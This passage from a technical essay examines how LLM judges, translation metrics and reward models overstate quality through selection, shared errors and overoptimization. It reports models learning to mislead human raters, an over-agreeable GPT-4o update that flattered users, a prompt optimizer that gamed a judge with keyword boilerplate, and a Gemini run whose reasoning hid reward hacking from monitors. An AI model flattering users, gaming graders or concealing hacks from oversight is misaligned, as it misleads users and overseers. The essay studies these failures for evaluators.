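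Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, created the two groups in the middle of the table. In one, GPT-4 wrote a slightly different instruction and ChatGPT answered it, producing a polished answer to the wrong request. In the other, GPT-4 wrote an appealing but unhelpful answer. Zeng and colleagues then checked every item by hand and corrected or discarded the unclear ones. Given a basic prompt to compare the answers, GPT-4 agreed with the labels only 76.6% of the time in each group. It would have agreed far more often if the labels had been its own judgements.

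GPT-4's involvement could still matter. Zeng and colleagues warn that evaluators based on GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage where GPT-4 wrote the bad answers. Skywork's training data may also have contained bad answers made in a similar way, which would help it on these items without any preference for GPT-4's judgements. This Skywork model was also trained before its developers removed the overlapping training prompts, and its retrained successor got about 7 fewer difficult-chat pairs right. The charge is that training gave the Skywork model GPT-4's preferences and the benchmark didn't reveal this, but the comparison can't separate that from the other explanations. Training the same model with and without the GPT-4 judgements would be a better test.

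Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeat this criticism in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and also point to a formatting cue in RewardBench's mathematics items. The correct solutions put the final answer in a box, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could pick the right solution from the formatting alone, and these items determine an eighth of the overall score. Input restriction would expose the cue immediately, but testing whether a particular reward model uses it would require swapping the formats.

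### When the people are wrong

Human labels can share a fault because the same kind of answer fools many people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people are fooled on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. In the other, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Before any training against a reward model, people misjudged 41% to 43% of the reading answers and 31% of the programs.

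In the programming study, a team choosing an evaluator by its agreement with people would have picked one that ran two tests over a more thorough one. Students in a pilot typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues built an automatic evaluator that passed any program that succeeded on the two easiest tests. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one student and another. Actual correctness, based on an average of 34 tests per problem, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the students' verdicts.

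The mistakes are in the labels before anyone tunes an evaluator on them, so tuning doesn't cause them. Tuning does copy them into the evaluator, and they then count as correct answers when the evaluator is tested on held-out labels from the same people.

Wen and colleagues mainly claimed that training a language model against such rewards makes its mistakes more persuasive. People accepted 41% to 47% of wrong reading answers before training and 65% to 70% after it, and their acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the reading result. They found that the reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model was given extracts so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86%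 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable.

Their ICLR Blogposts article describes repeating one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human study. Their criticism weakens the claim about what training normally does, but people did make the errors that Wen and colleagues recorded. But those error rates may not be typical, because many answers came from a model that had not seen the relevant part of the passage.

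Teams often look for labelling mistakes by reviewing the items on which the judge and the staff disagree, but this misses any mistake that both make. The retailer's judge and staff disagreed on 35 held-out answers, so any shared mistakes are among the other 165. Suppose a senior employee with plenty of time rechecks a random 50 of the 135 answers that both passed, and finds five that should have failed. Then about 10% of the 135, or 13 to 14 answers, are probably shared mistakes. Even if the employee found none, the rate could still be as high as 6%.

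### An over-agreeable update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so agreeableness is a cue in the sense used above. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the behaviour. It then tested the update on a small share of users and saw good results in their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. The test was independent in the usual sense because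 the conversations were new, but some of its evidence came from the same kind of rating that had helped cause the problem.

The offline evaluations also looked good, but they missed the fault because none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In what OpenAI called an early assessment, it said that tuning contributed to the fault and that the user test hid it. OpenAI did not say how much of the change came from the ratings.

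OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised ways for more users to test models and give direct feedback before release. More thumbs-up ratings would have measured the update's popularity more precisely without showing that it was too agreeable, though written comments might have shown this. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. It later committed to blocking launches over such qualitative warnings even when user tests look good.

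## Grading systems that were selected or trained with the evaluator

Even if the team has measured a judge's accuracy fairly, the judge can overstate a chatbot's quality when it helped choose the answers it later grades or train the chatbot that wrote them. Suppose one of the retailer's chatbots writes 16 drafts for each question and the judge picks the one the customer sees. The judge is more likely to pick a draft that it overrates, and if the team then scores the chosen answers with the same judge, that draft gets the same inflated score.

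### How much selection adds to a score

Suppose the judge's score for a draft has two parts:

score = quality + error

Across the drafts for one question, the two parts of the score, quality and error, are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is fairly good, since its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality. The standard deviation of the scores is √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 2.5 points above average (1.77 × 1.41). Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that lead, and the winning draft's quality is only about 1.25 points above average.

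Hu and Tang's formula for prompts splits a winner's lead in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the equivalent result for reward models.

Letting the judge pick is still worthwhile because customers get better answers, but the judge's scores can mislead the team when it compares chatbots. Say a rival chatbot writes only one draft, but its answers are 1.5 points better than the first chatbot's average draft. The judge will score the rival at 1.5 and the first chatbot at 2.5, even though the rival's answers are better.

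Evaluating with a different judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. In the table, the second judge's errors are as large as the first's and have a 0.5 correlation with them.

| Drafts per question | Gain reported by the judge that picked | Gain reported by the second judge | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 2.49 | 1.66 |

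The second judge's scores are inflated by half as much as the first's, so with 16 drafts it would still rank the two chatbots in the wrong order. A judge whose errors were unrelated to the first judge's would measure the real gain correctly on average, even if its scores were much noisier.

Selection also makes the judge's scores less informative about the answers it picked. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 across all drafts to about 0.48 across the winners. The winners all have high scores, so they differ mostly in ways the scores don't reflect.

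### Metric interference in machine translation

Translation researchers now use their automated evaluators, which they call metrics, to choose training data and final translations as well as to grade systems. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this overlap "metric interference". They tested two forms of it in four translation directions and found the largest effects in translation from English to Chinese.

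In the first test, researchers trained four copies of a small language model, Gemma 2B, each on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They drew one set at random and used a different metric to select each of the other three. All three metrics scored every model trained on filtered data above the one trained on random data, so filtering probably helped. But each metric gave its best score to the model trained on the data it had selected, so the scores don't show which filter was best.

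In the second test, a larger model wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence, and a metric selected one. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single translation by taking the most probable next word at each step. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, while chrF and BLEU measure overlap with a human translation.

| Method of choosing the translation | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
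|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET picks | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT picks | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Selecting translations with COMET raised their COMET score by 1.2 points. If COMET had not also been used for selection, a gap that large would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But BLEURT scored the same translations slightly below the baseline, and COMET also scored BLEURT's selections slightly below it. Results were similar for language-model judges on Chinese-to-English translation. When the judge Prometheus 2 selected the translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell by 0.8 points.

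These averages hide some of the distortion. Pombal and colleagues also looked at individual translations and found that those selected with COMET scored higher on COMET even when their chrF scores had not changed. For about a third of the sentences, one metric improved and the other did not. Human ratings showed the same kind of distortion.

Related metrics are affected too. When BLEURT was used for selection, COMET's scores shifted in the same direction relative to chrF, though by less. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to similar training data and designs. COMET and BLEURT scores have a correlation of 0.75 across individual translations, but some of that comes from both metrics tracking real quality, so the correlation between their errors could be lower.

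This can distort a ranking, as it did at WMT24, a 2024 translation competition. One entry, Tower-v2, used the metric COMET to pick its translations. The organizers' automatic ranking used two other neural metrics, MetricX-XL and CometKiwi-XL, but still put Tower-v2 first in all 11 language pairs, while the human raters' ranking did not.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not help to choose. It then replaces the affected system's COMET scores with its predictions. They tested MintAdjust on the WMT24 entries by scoring how closely a metric matches people's comparisons of pairs of systems, where 1 is a perfect match.

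| Metric | All pairs with Tower-v2 | Pairs with high-quality systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| Best other single metric | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made almost no difference on average, although it was more consistent across languages and helped slightly with the best systems. Switching to another single metric was no better than keeping COMET. One version of MintAdjust reached 0.8656 across all pairs, but it was the best of 18 versions compared on the same human rankings, so that figure is probably somewhat too high. The method is inherently limited because the metrics it relies on share some of COMET's errors.

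### Reward that rises while quality falls

In the arithmetic above, quality always rises with the score, but more slowly. With stronger optimization, quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with models based on GPT-3.

Human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This reference model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model's answers against each small reward model, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers or by using reinforcement learning to adjust the language model's weights to raise the reward. The reference model scored the results.

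The small reward model's score rose throughout, while the reference score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. These formulas fitted the reference score, R, with zero as the starting level:

Best of n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly it fades. Both depend on the method and on the small reward model. With best of n, the reference score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α / β. With reinforcement learning, it peaks where ln d = α / β − 1. Larger reward models and more training labels both raised the reference score that optimization could reach.

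For best of n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula breaks down very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The reference model defined quality in this experiment, so its labels were correct by definition, and the fall in the reference score came entirely from the small models' failure to reproduce its scores. Gao and colleagues point out that simple random error cannot explain the fall, because the reference score would then have kept rising with the reward. Some errors must have been larger or more one-sided among the answers that optimization favoured.

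A penalty on moving away from the original language model did not improve the trade-off either. It raised the small model's score at a given KL divergence, but not the reference score, so its effect was much like that of stopping earlier. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out labels were equally robust to optimization. Held-out labels may therefore help a team choose a reward model, but the team would also need reliable grades for the optimized answers to find the peak.

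### How the peak depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more training labels. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They treat optimization as a choice among answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the average gain in true reward is at most

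σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the probability that any given answer is a candidate for a new prompt. The first term in the minimum limits what optimization can gain, and the second limits what the labels can teach. The limit from K has the same form as Russo and Zou's limit on overstated agreement.

Once K reaches ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimization cannot raise the limit and may exploit the reward model's errors. With best of n, K is roughly ln n − 1, so the theory implies that a developer with ten times as many comparisons could usefully pick from about ten times as many answers. The gain would grow much more slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4.

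Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the highest reference score that each reward model could reach by picking from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, and one based on ln M explained 99.0%. A curve based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. For the larger reward models, √(ln M) fit better than ln M by small but statistically significant margins. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the comparison labels.

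The results clearly show diminishing returns, but the cause is less clear. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The peak could have risen because the prompts were more varied, rather than because there were more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also used the reference scores to find the best number of answers to pick from. A developer without a reference model would have to guess that number, and would probably do worse than the curve suggests.

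### Systems that contain their own judge

Retrieval systems find documents and often write an answer from them. Developers increasingly build judges into these systems, for example to reorder search results or filter training data. Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that this gradually invalidates the evidence that the judges are accurate:

1. Researchers compare a judge's rankings with human rankings on existing systems, most of which do not contain a judge.
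2. The good results encourage developers to build the same or similar judges into new systems.
3. The new systems' outputs now favour whatever the judge rewards, so the earlier comparison no longer applies to them.
4. A leaderboard based on the judge may rank a worse system higher, and others may then adopt that system.

Dietz illustrates the circularity with BM25, a standard search formula. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score regardless of its quality. Dietz also expects judges to become unable to tell the best systems apart, because those systems will all satisfy everything the judge can check.

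The usual safeguards include combining several judges, varying the prompts and hiding the labels. Dietz objects that developers can build these safeguards into their systems too, but cannot build in human judgement in the same way, and therefore recommends collecting fresh human judgements on current systems in every cycle. However, developers also train on human ratings, as OpenAI did before the over-agreeable GPT-4o update, so the distinction between automated judges and people is less sharp than Dietz suggests. Dietz's paper includes no experiment of its own, but Tower-v2's results at WMT24 fit the argument well.

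A system can also adapt to a judge that is not part of it. Wahi describes an agent that reviewed contracts, and a judge that compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. A language model repeatedly rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the pass rate. It detected that the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

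The size of that jump is uncertain. None of Wahi's test suites has a number of cases that could produce both percentages, so they probably come from different and fairly small sets of answers. The unchanged precision is more informative, because it measures the agent's work separately from its wording. In another case, a data error had labeled some contracts with missing tax clauses as compliant. The optimizing model removed the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt, which made the agent's answers match the wrong labels.

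Google has described a similar effect on a model's written reasoning. Developers often read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the reasoning itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The accident happened in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model.

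During the run, the model's reasoning used hacking-related words 61% less often, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. Anyone who measured hacking by counting hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

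In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the vocabulary stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty suppressed the wording, but is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, which may have increased for other reasons. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Judges that share ancestry with the graded system

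A judge that is not part of the system it grades may still be biased if the two have a common origin. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family of models for evaluation, but warns that some bias may remain because different families train on overlapping text.

Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers written by an existing one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge overrates students trained on its own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the students against one another.

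The leakage score compares the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it gets from both teachers in the pair. If each teacher gave its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, the score would be 20%. The table gives averages over two sets of test questions.

| Teachers that also judged | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
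| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have had little bias towards their own students, or they may reward similar features. If they reward similar features, each would also overrate the other's student, and the score would not show this bias because it measures only the difference between the two judges. Comparing both judges with human ratings would distinguish the two explanations.

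In further tests with GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge. It was also larger when the teacher and judge were more closely related. Li and colleagues considered three relationships: the closest, in which both are the same model, and two looser ones, in which one model descends from the other or both belong to the same family. Smaller students tended to get higher leakage scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn repeated surface features, such as formatting, which the judge would then reward.

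### How much judges favour their own answers

The simplest case is a model grading its own answers. Early studies found that judges often favoured their own answers, but a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with verifiable answers and found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers coincided with better performance. Judges still showed harmful bias on questions they had answered badly.

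Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even much of this remaining bias comes from how the experiments were designed. A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to grade answers to it, and will then often pick a wrong one, whoever wrote it. To allow for this, they took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competing answer. They replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the competing answer, and measured how often the judge chose it. They count as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own answer than the replacement.

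Across four earlier experimental designs, this comparison explained an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. The lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* overstates this finding by describing the 89.6% as the share of reported instances without real self-preference.

The average also hides a pattern that matters for teams using strong judges. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended questions. It covers only answers that a panel of three other models judged worse than the competitor's.

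| Judge's size (parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger judges chose their own worse answers less often, but a larger share of those choices was specific to their own answers. For the largest, that share was over half. The comparison may also miss some bias, because if a replacement answer came from a related model, subtracting the votes for it would remove any preference for the whole model family.

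This criticism doesn't apply directly to preference leakage. When a judge guesses on hard questions, its guesses shouldn't systematically favour the student trained on its own answers over the other student. Guessing should therefore add noise to the leakage score rather than raise it.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A team might avoid relatives altogether and use a panel of judges from different companies. This helps less than it seems if the judges tend to be wrong about the same answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges' verdicts with trusted labels and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. With n judges and an average correlation of r, the panel provides about as much evidence as

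n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Their main panel consisted of five open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5. This affects comparisons between systems. In 28% of samples from one category of questions, a test that counted every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

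More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged about 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Among the leading models tested, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07.

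If the errors in judges' scores were correlated to the same degree, a second leading judge would be a poor check on a system selected with the first. With 16 drafts, its scores would show a gain of about 1.95 when the real gain was 1.25. A small open judge would be noisier, but grading more answers can reduce noise, while it can't reduce a shared bias. A less accurate judge with different errors could therefore be more useful for detecting this kind of inflation than a more accurate one with similar errors.

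Some of the correlation may come from wrong labels. If good judges all give the right verdict on a mislabelled item, they all appear to make the same mistake. If half of the leading judges' apparent errors were really wrong labels and their true errors were independent, the measured correlation would still be about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation for the ten open judges. But those judges made many more errors of their own, so the test is weak evidence about the most accurate judges.

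### Gains that people confirm

Selecting with a judge can be useful even when it inflates scores. Dietz stresses that reordering search results with a judge called UMBRELA improved several retrieval systems according to human assessors.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence from translation. Tan and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 models write up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and used a version of CometKiwi to choose one. They kept that metric out of the final evaluation to guard against metric interference. For English to Japanese, they also had four bilingual annotators rate translations of 50 passages for each model.

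| Model size (parameters) | Human rating, one translation | Human rating, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Ratings rose for every model, and most for the smaller ones. The professional reference translations averaged 73.5, slightly below the largest model's chosen translations. With only 50 passages, the smaller gains are uncertain, but a rise for every model and large gains for the small ones would be hard to explain by chance. Because the annotators did not choose the translations, the selection could inflate their ratings only if they shared the metric's errors.

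The same procedure failed for translation from English to Icelandic, a language the models were much worse at. Many of the translations included words from other languages, such as Chinese. The neural metrics' scores still rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, while BLEU and a variant of chrF fell for every model except the largest. Those overlap measures reflected the problem in Icelandic, but they were misleading for the languages the models were good at. In those languages, they never ranked a small model with many candidates above a larger one with a single translation, although the Japanese annotators sometimes did.

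## Refitting an evaluator as questions and models change

A team that tuned its judge last year fitted it to that year's questions and chatbots. Refitting on current material usually makes the judge more accurate, but every refit carries the risks of tuning again and changes the judge's scoring scale.

### Early judges that did well on their own tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* examined four judges fine-tuned from open models. Each roughly matched GPT-4 on at least one test set its own developers had built. JudgeLM, for example, reached 82.4% on its own test, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4. But on a set of multi-turn conversations, JudgeLM scored 48.7%, the best of the four scored 55.2%, and GPT-4 scored 66.9%. In Zeng and colleagues' four groups of comparisons, one answer is polished but worse. All four judges scored below 50%, the rate for guessing, on every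 group, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%.

Changing the judges' instructions made little difference, which fits the study's description of them as task-specific classifiers. When asked to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept to their old output format. A much smaller model that outputs only a label nearly matched JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test (81.3%) and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's (72.3% to 69.0%). On the test for a third judge, Auto-J, the small model scored only 31.7% to Auto-J's 53.6%, so the description fits some judges better than others.

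Newer models can do some of this grading without tuning. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 untuned models with at most 14 billion parameters. The best of them, Phi-4, marked solutions right or wrong with 89.6% accuracy when given a reference answer. But it ranked ninth at rating open-ended conversations, where its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with those of much larger models. Tuning may therefore be unnecessary for a team that can write reference answers, but the case for it is stronger without them.

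### Newer models and unseen questions

Singh and colleagues varied questions and responses separately. They used olympiad-style mathematics questions and, in a second set of experiments, multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Both kinds have known answers, so the labels did not depend on anyone's opinion. The weak models, which were mostly older, answered 17% to 26% of the mathematics questions correctly, and the strong models answered 42% to 50%. Each comparison paired a right and a wrong response from the same model. A judge earned credit only if it picked the right response whichever order the two were shown in, so random guessing would score 25%.

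Singh and colleagues trained three language models as judges, using three recipes:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the judge imitates explanations by GPT-4o that led to the right verdict.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), the judge learns to make those explanations more likely than ones that led to the wrong verdict.
- The combined recipe does both at once.

The table shows accuracy on unseen mathematics questions with the combined recipe.

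| Judge | Strong responses: untuned | Strong responses: trained on weak | Strong responses: trained on strong | Weak responses: trained on weak | Weak responses: trained on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 58.5% | 57.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 71.4% | 68.5% |

Tuning on weak models' responses gave most of the benefit. It raised accuracy on strong models' responses by 24 to 28 points, and training on strong models' responses instead added another 4 to 8. Across all three recipes, the gain from using strong models' responses ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points and was smallest with supervised fine-tuning. (The paper's text gives 7.6 as the gain for Mistral 24B with DPO, but its accuracy figures give 4.4 for that judge.) On the multiple-choice questions, the gain was 1.3 to 4.4 points.

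Judges trained on weak responses were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on strong responses than on weak ones, and Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges are not future-proof. But the untuned models also did worse on the strong responses, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average drop was 3.6 points for the tuned judges and 3.5 for the untuned ones, and most of it may be because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. The gain from retraining is better evidence for the conclusion, because it compares two judges on the same responses.

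Judges retrained on strong responses lost little accuracy on older, weaker ones. On these, they were on average 1.1 points less accurate than judges trained on weak responses, with results ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better.

Scores often fell more with new questions than with new models. Mistral 24B, trained on strong responses with the combined recipe, scored 81.3% on new responses to its training questions and 71.1% on new questions. The mathematics judges lost about 5 points on average. The untuned models' scores on the two sets of questions differed by at most 1.7 points, so the new questions were not much harder. The judges had learned something specific to the training questions, perhaps their answers. A team that put the same questions in its tuning and held-out sets would have reported 81.3% for Mistral 24B.

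Continual training updates the old judge on new responses, which takes less compute than training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues took judges trained with DPO on weak responses and trained them on strong ones for about 1,000 more steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge.

| Judge | Strong responses: old judge | Strong responses: updated | Strong responses: new judge | Weak responses: old judge | Weak responses: updated | Weak responses: new judge |
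|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

The updated judges stayed about 4 points behind the new ones on strong responses and had no consistent advantage on weak ones. This conflicts with the paper's text, which calls continual training more balanced and says that the advantage of a new judge nearly disappears for two of the three models. On these figures, continual training saves computing time but loses much of the benefit of refitting. A longer update, or one that mixed old and new responses, might do better.

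### Retuning a prompt after a sudden change

Kleinkop and colleagues tested what happens when the material changes between refits. Their judge graded streams of 500 turns from e-commerce conversations, and software retuned its prompt at growing intervals. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring turns. In one type of stream, GPT-5.4 nano was the judge and the software retuned the prompt by rewriting the scoring rubric. The tuned prompt's error was 58% lower than the original prompt's just before the change and 12% higher just after it. The next retuning brought the error to 11% below the original's, and by the end of the stream it was 25% below.

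Every tuning method lost some of its advantage after the change, and nearly all recovered only part of it. Kleinkop and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with prompts becoming too specialized, but they did not establish the cause. A team would have missed the loss if it had tested only on a held-out set collected before the change, because the tuned prompt would still have been far ahead on that set.

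The rubric method's overall error fell from 0.53 to 0.47 when the program retuned sooner, each time the average error over the last 20 scored turns reached 0.4 on the five-point scale. But the program received accurate human scores immediately after every turn. A real team would have fewer labels and get them later, so it would notice the change more slowly.

### Refitting a reward model during training

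Reward models face a faster version of this problem, because training against them quickly changes the outputs. One remedy is to refit the reward model between rounds of training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds. Each went as follows:

1. The current language model writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. A labeller marks the better answer. Wolf and colleagues used a reference model with 7 billion parameters in place of people.
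3. The developers fit a new reward model to the labels, starting from the same checkpoint each time.
4. They train a language model to raise the new reward, and use it to write the answers for the next round.

In the first round, the reference score fell below zero once training had moved the language model far from its original version. Each round restarted from that original version, and by the fourth, the score stayed positive even when the model had moved just as far. The gap between the reward and the reference score had narrowed, but the improvements shrank after the third round, and the model still exploited the reward to some extent.

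The results also depended on which labels the developers used. Using all the labels from every round worked best. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons worked less well, and a sample of 1,000 from all rounds was only slightly better. By the fourth round the full pool was four times as large, so its advantage probably came mostly from the number of labels rather than from mixing rounds. The latest 1,000 comparisons still prevented the collapse seen in the first round, which had used just as many. This is good evidence that labels on current outputs are more useful than the same number of labels on old ones.

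Refitting the reward model did not fix a language model that had already learned to exploit it. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's language model instead of restarting, its average reference score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their models were very small. The language model had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. Their simulated labeller also applied the same standard in every round, whereas people may be easier to fool as a model's answers become more persuasive.

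Some newer methods update the reward model continuously. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) does so at every training step through self-supervision on the current model's answers, which requires no new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model access to the language model's internal activations, so that it can track changes with little overhead. Such methods can keep a reward model current with the language model's outputs, but without new labels they provide no outside evidence of whether those outputs are good.

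The advice to match a reward model to the language model it trains comes from *RewardBench 2*. The paper used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. All but the weakest of the reward models that matched it in both starting checkpoint and training prompts raised that average to about 60, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to help, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark.

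Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. A shared base model was therefore not enough. The study did not test why, and it trained only one language model, so the rule may not be general. Matching mattered much less when the reward models only picked the best of 16 answers. In that use, benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87 across 113 reward models.

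A developer can train a model with a closely related reward model and still follow the advice to grade it with an unrelated judge. RewardBench 2 measured the trained model on separate tasks, so a reward model's preference for its relatives could not inflate the result.

### Labels from deployment

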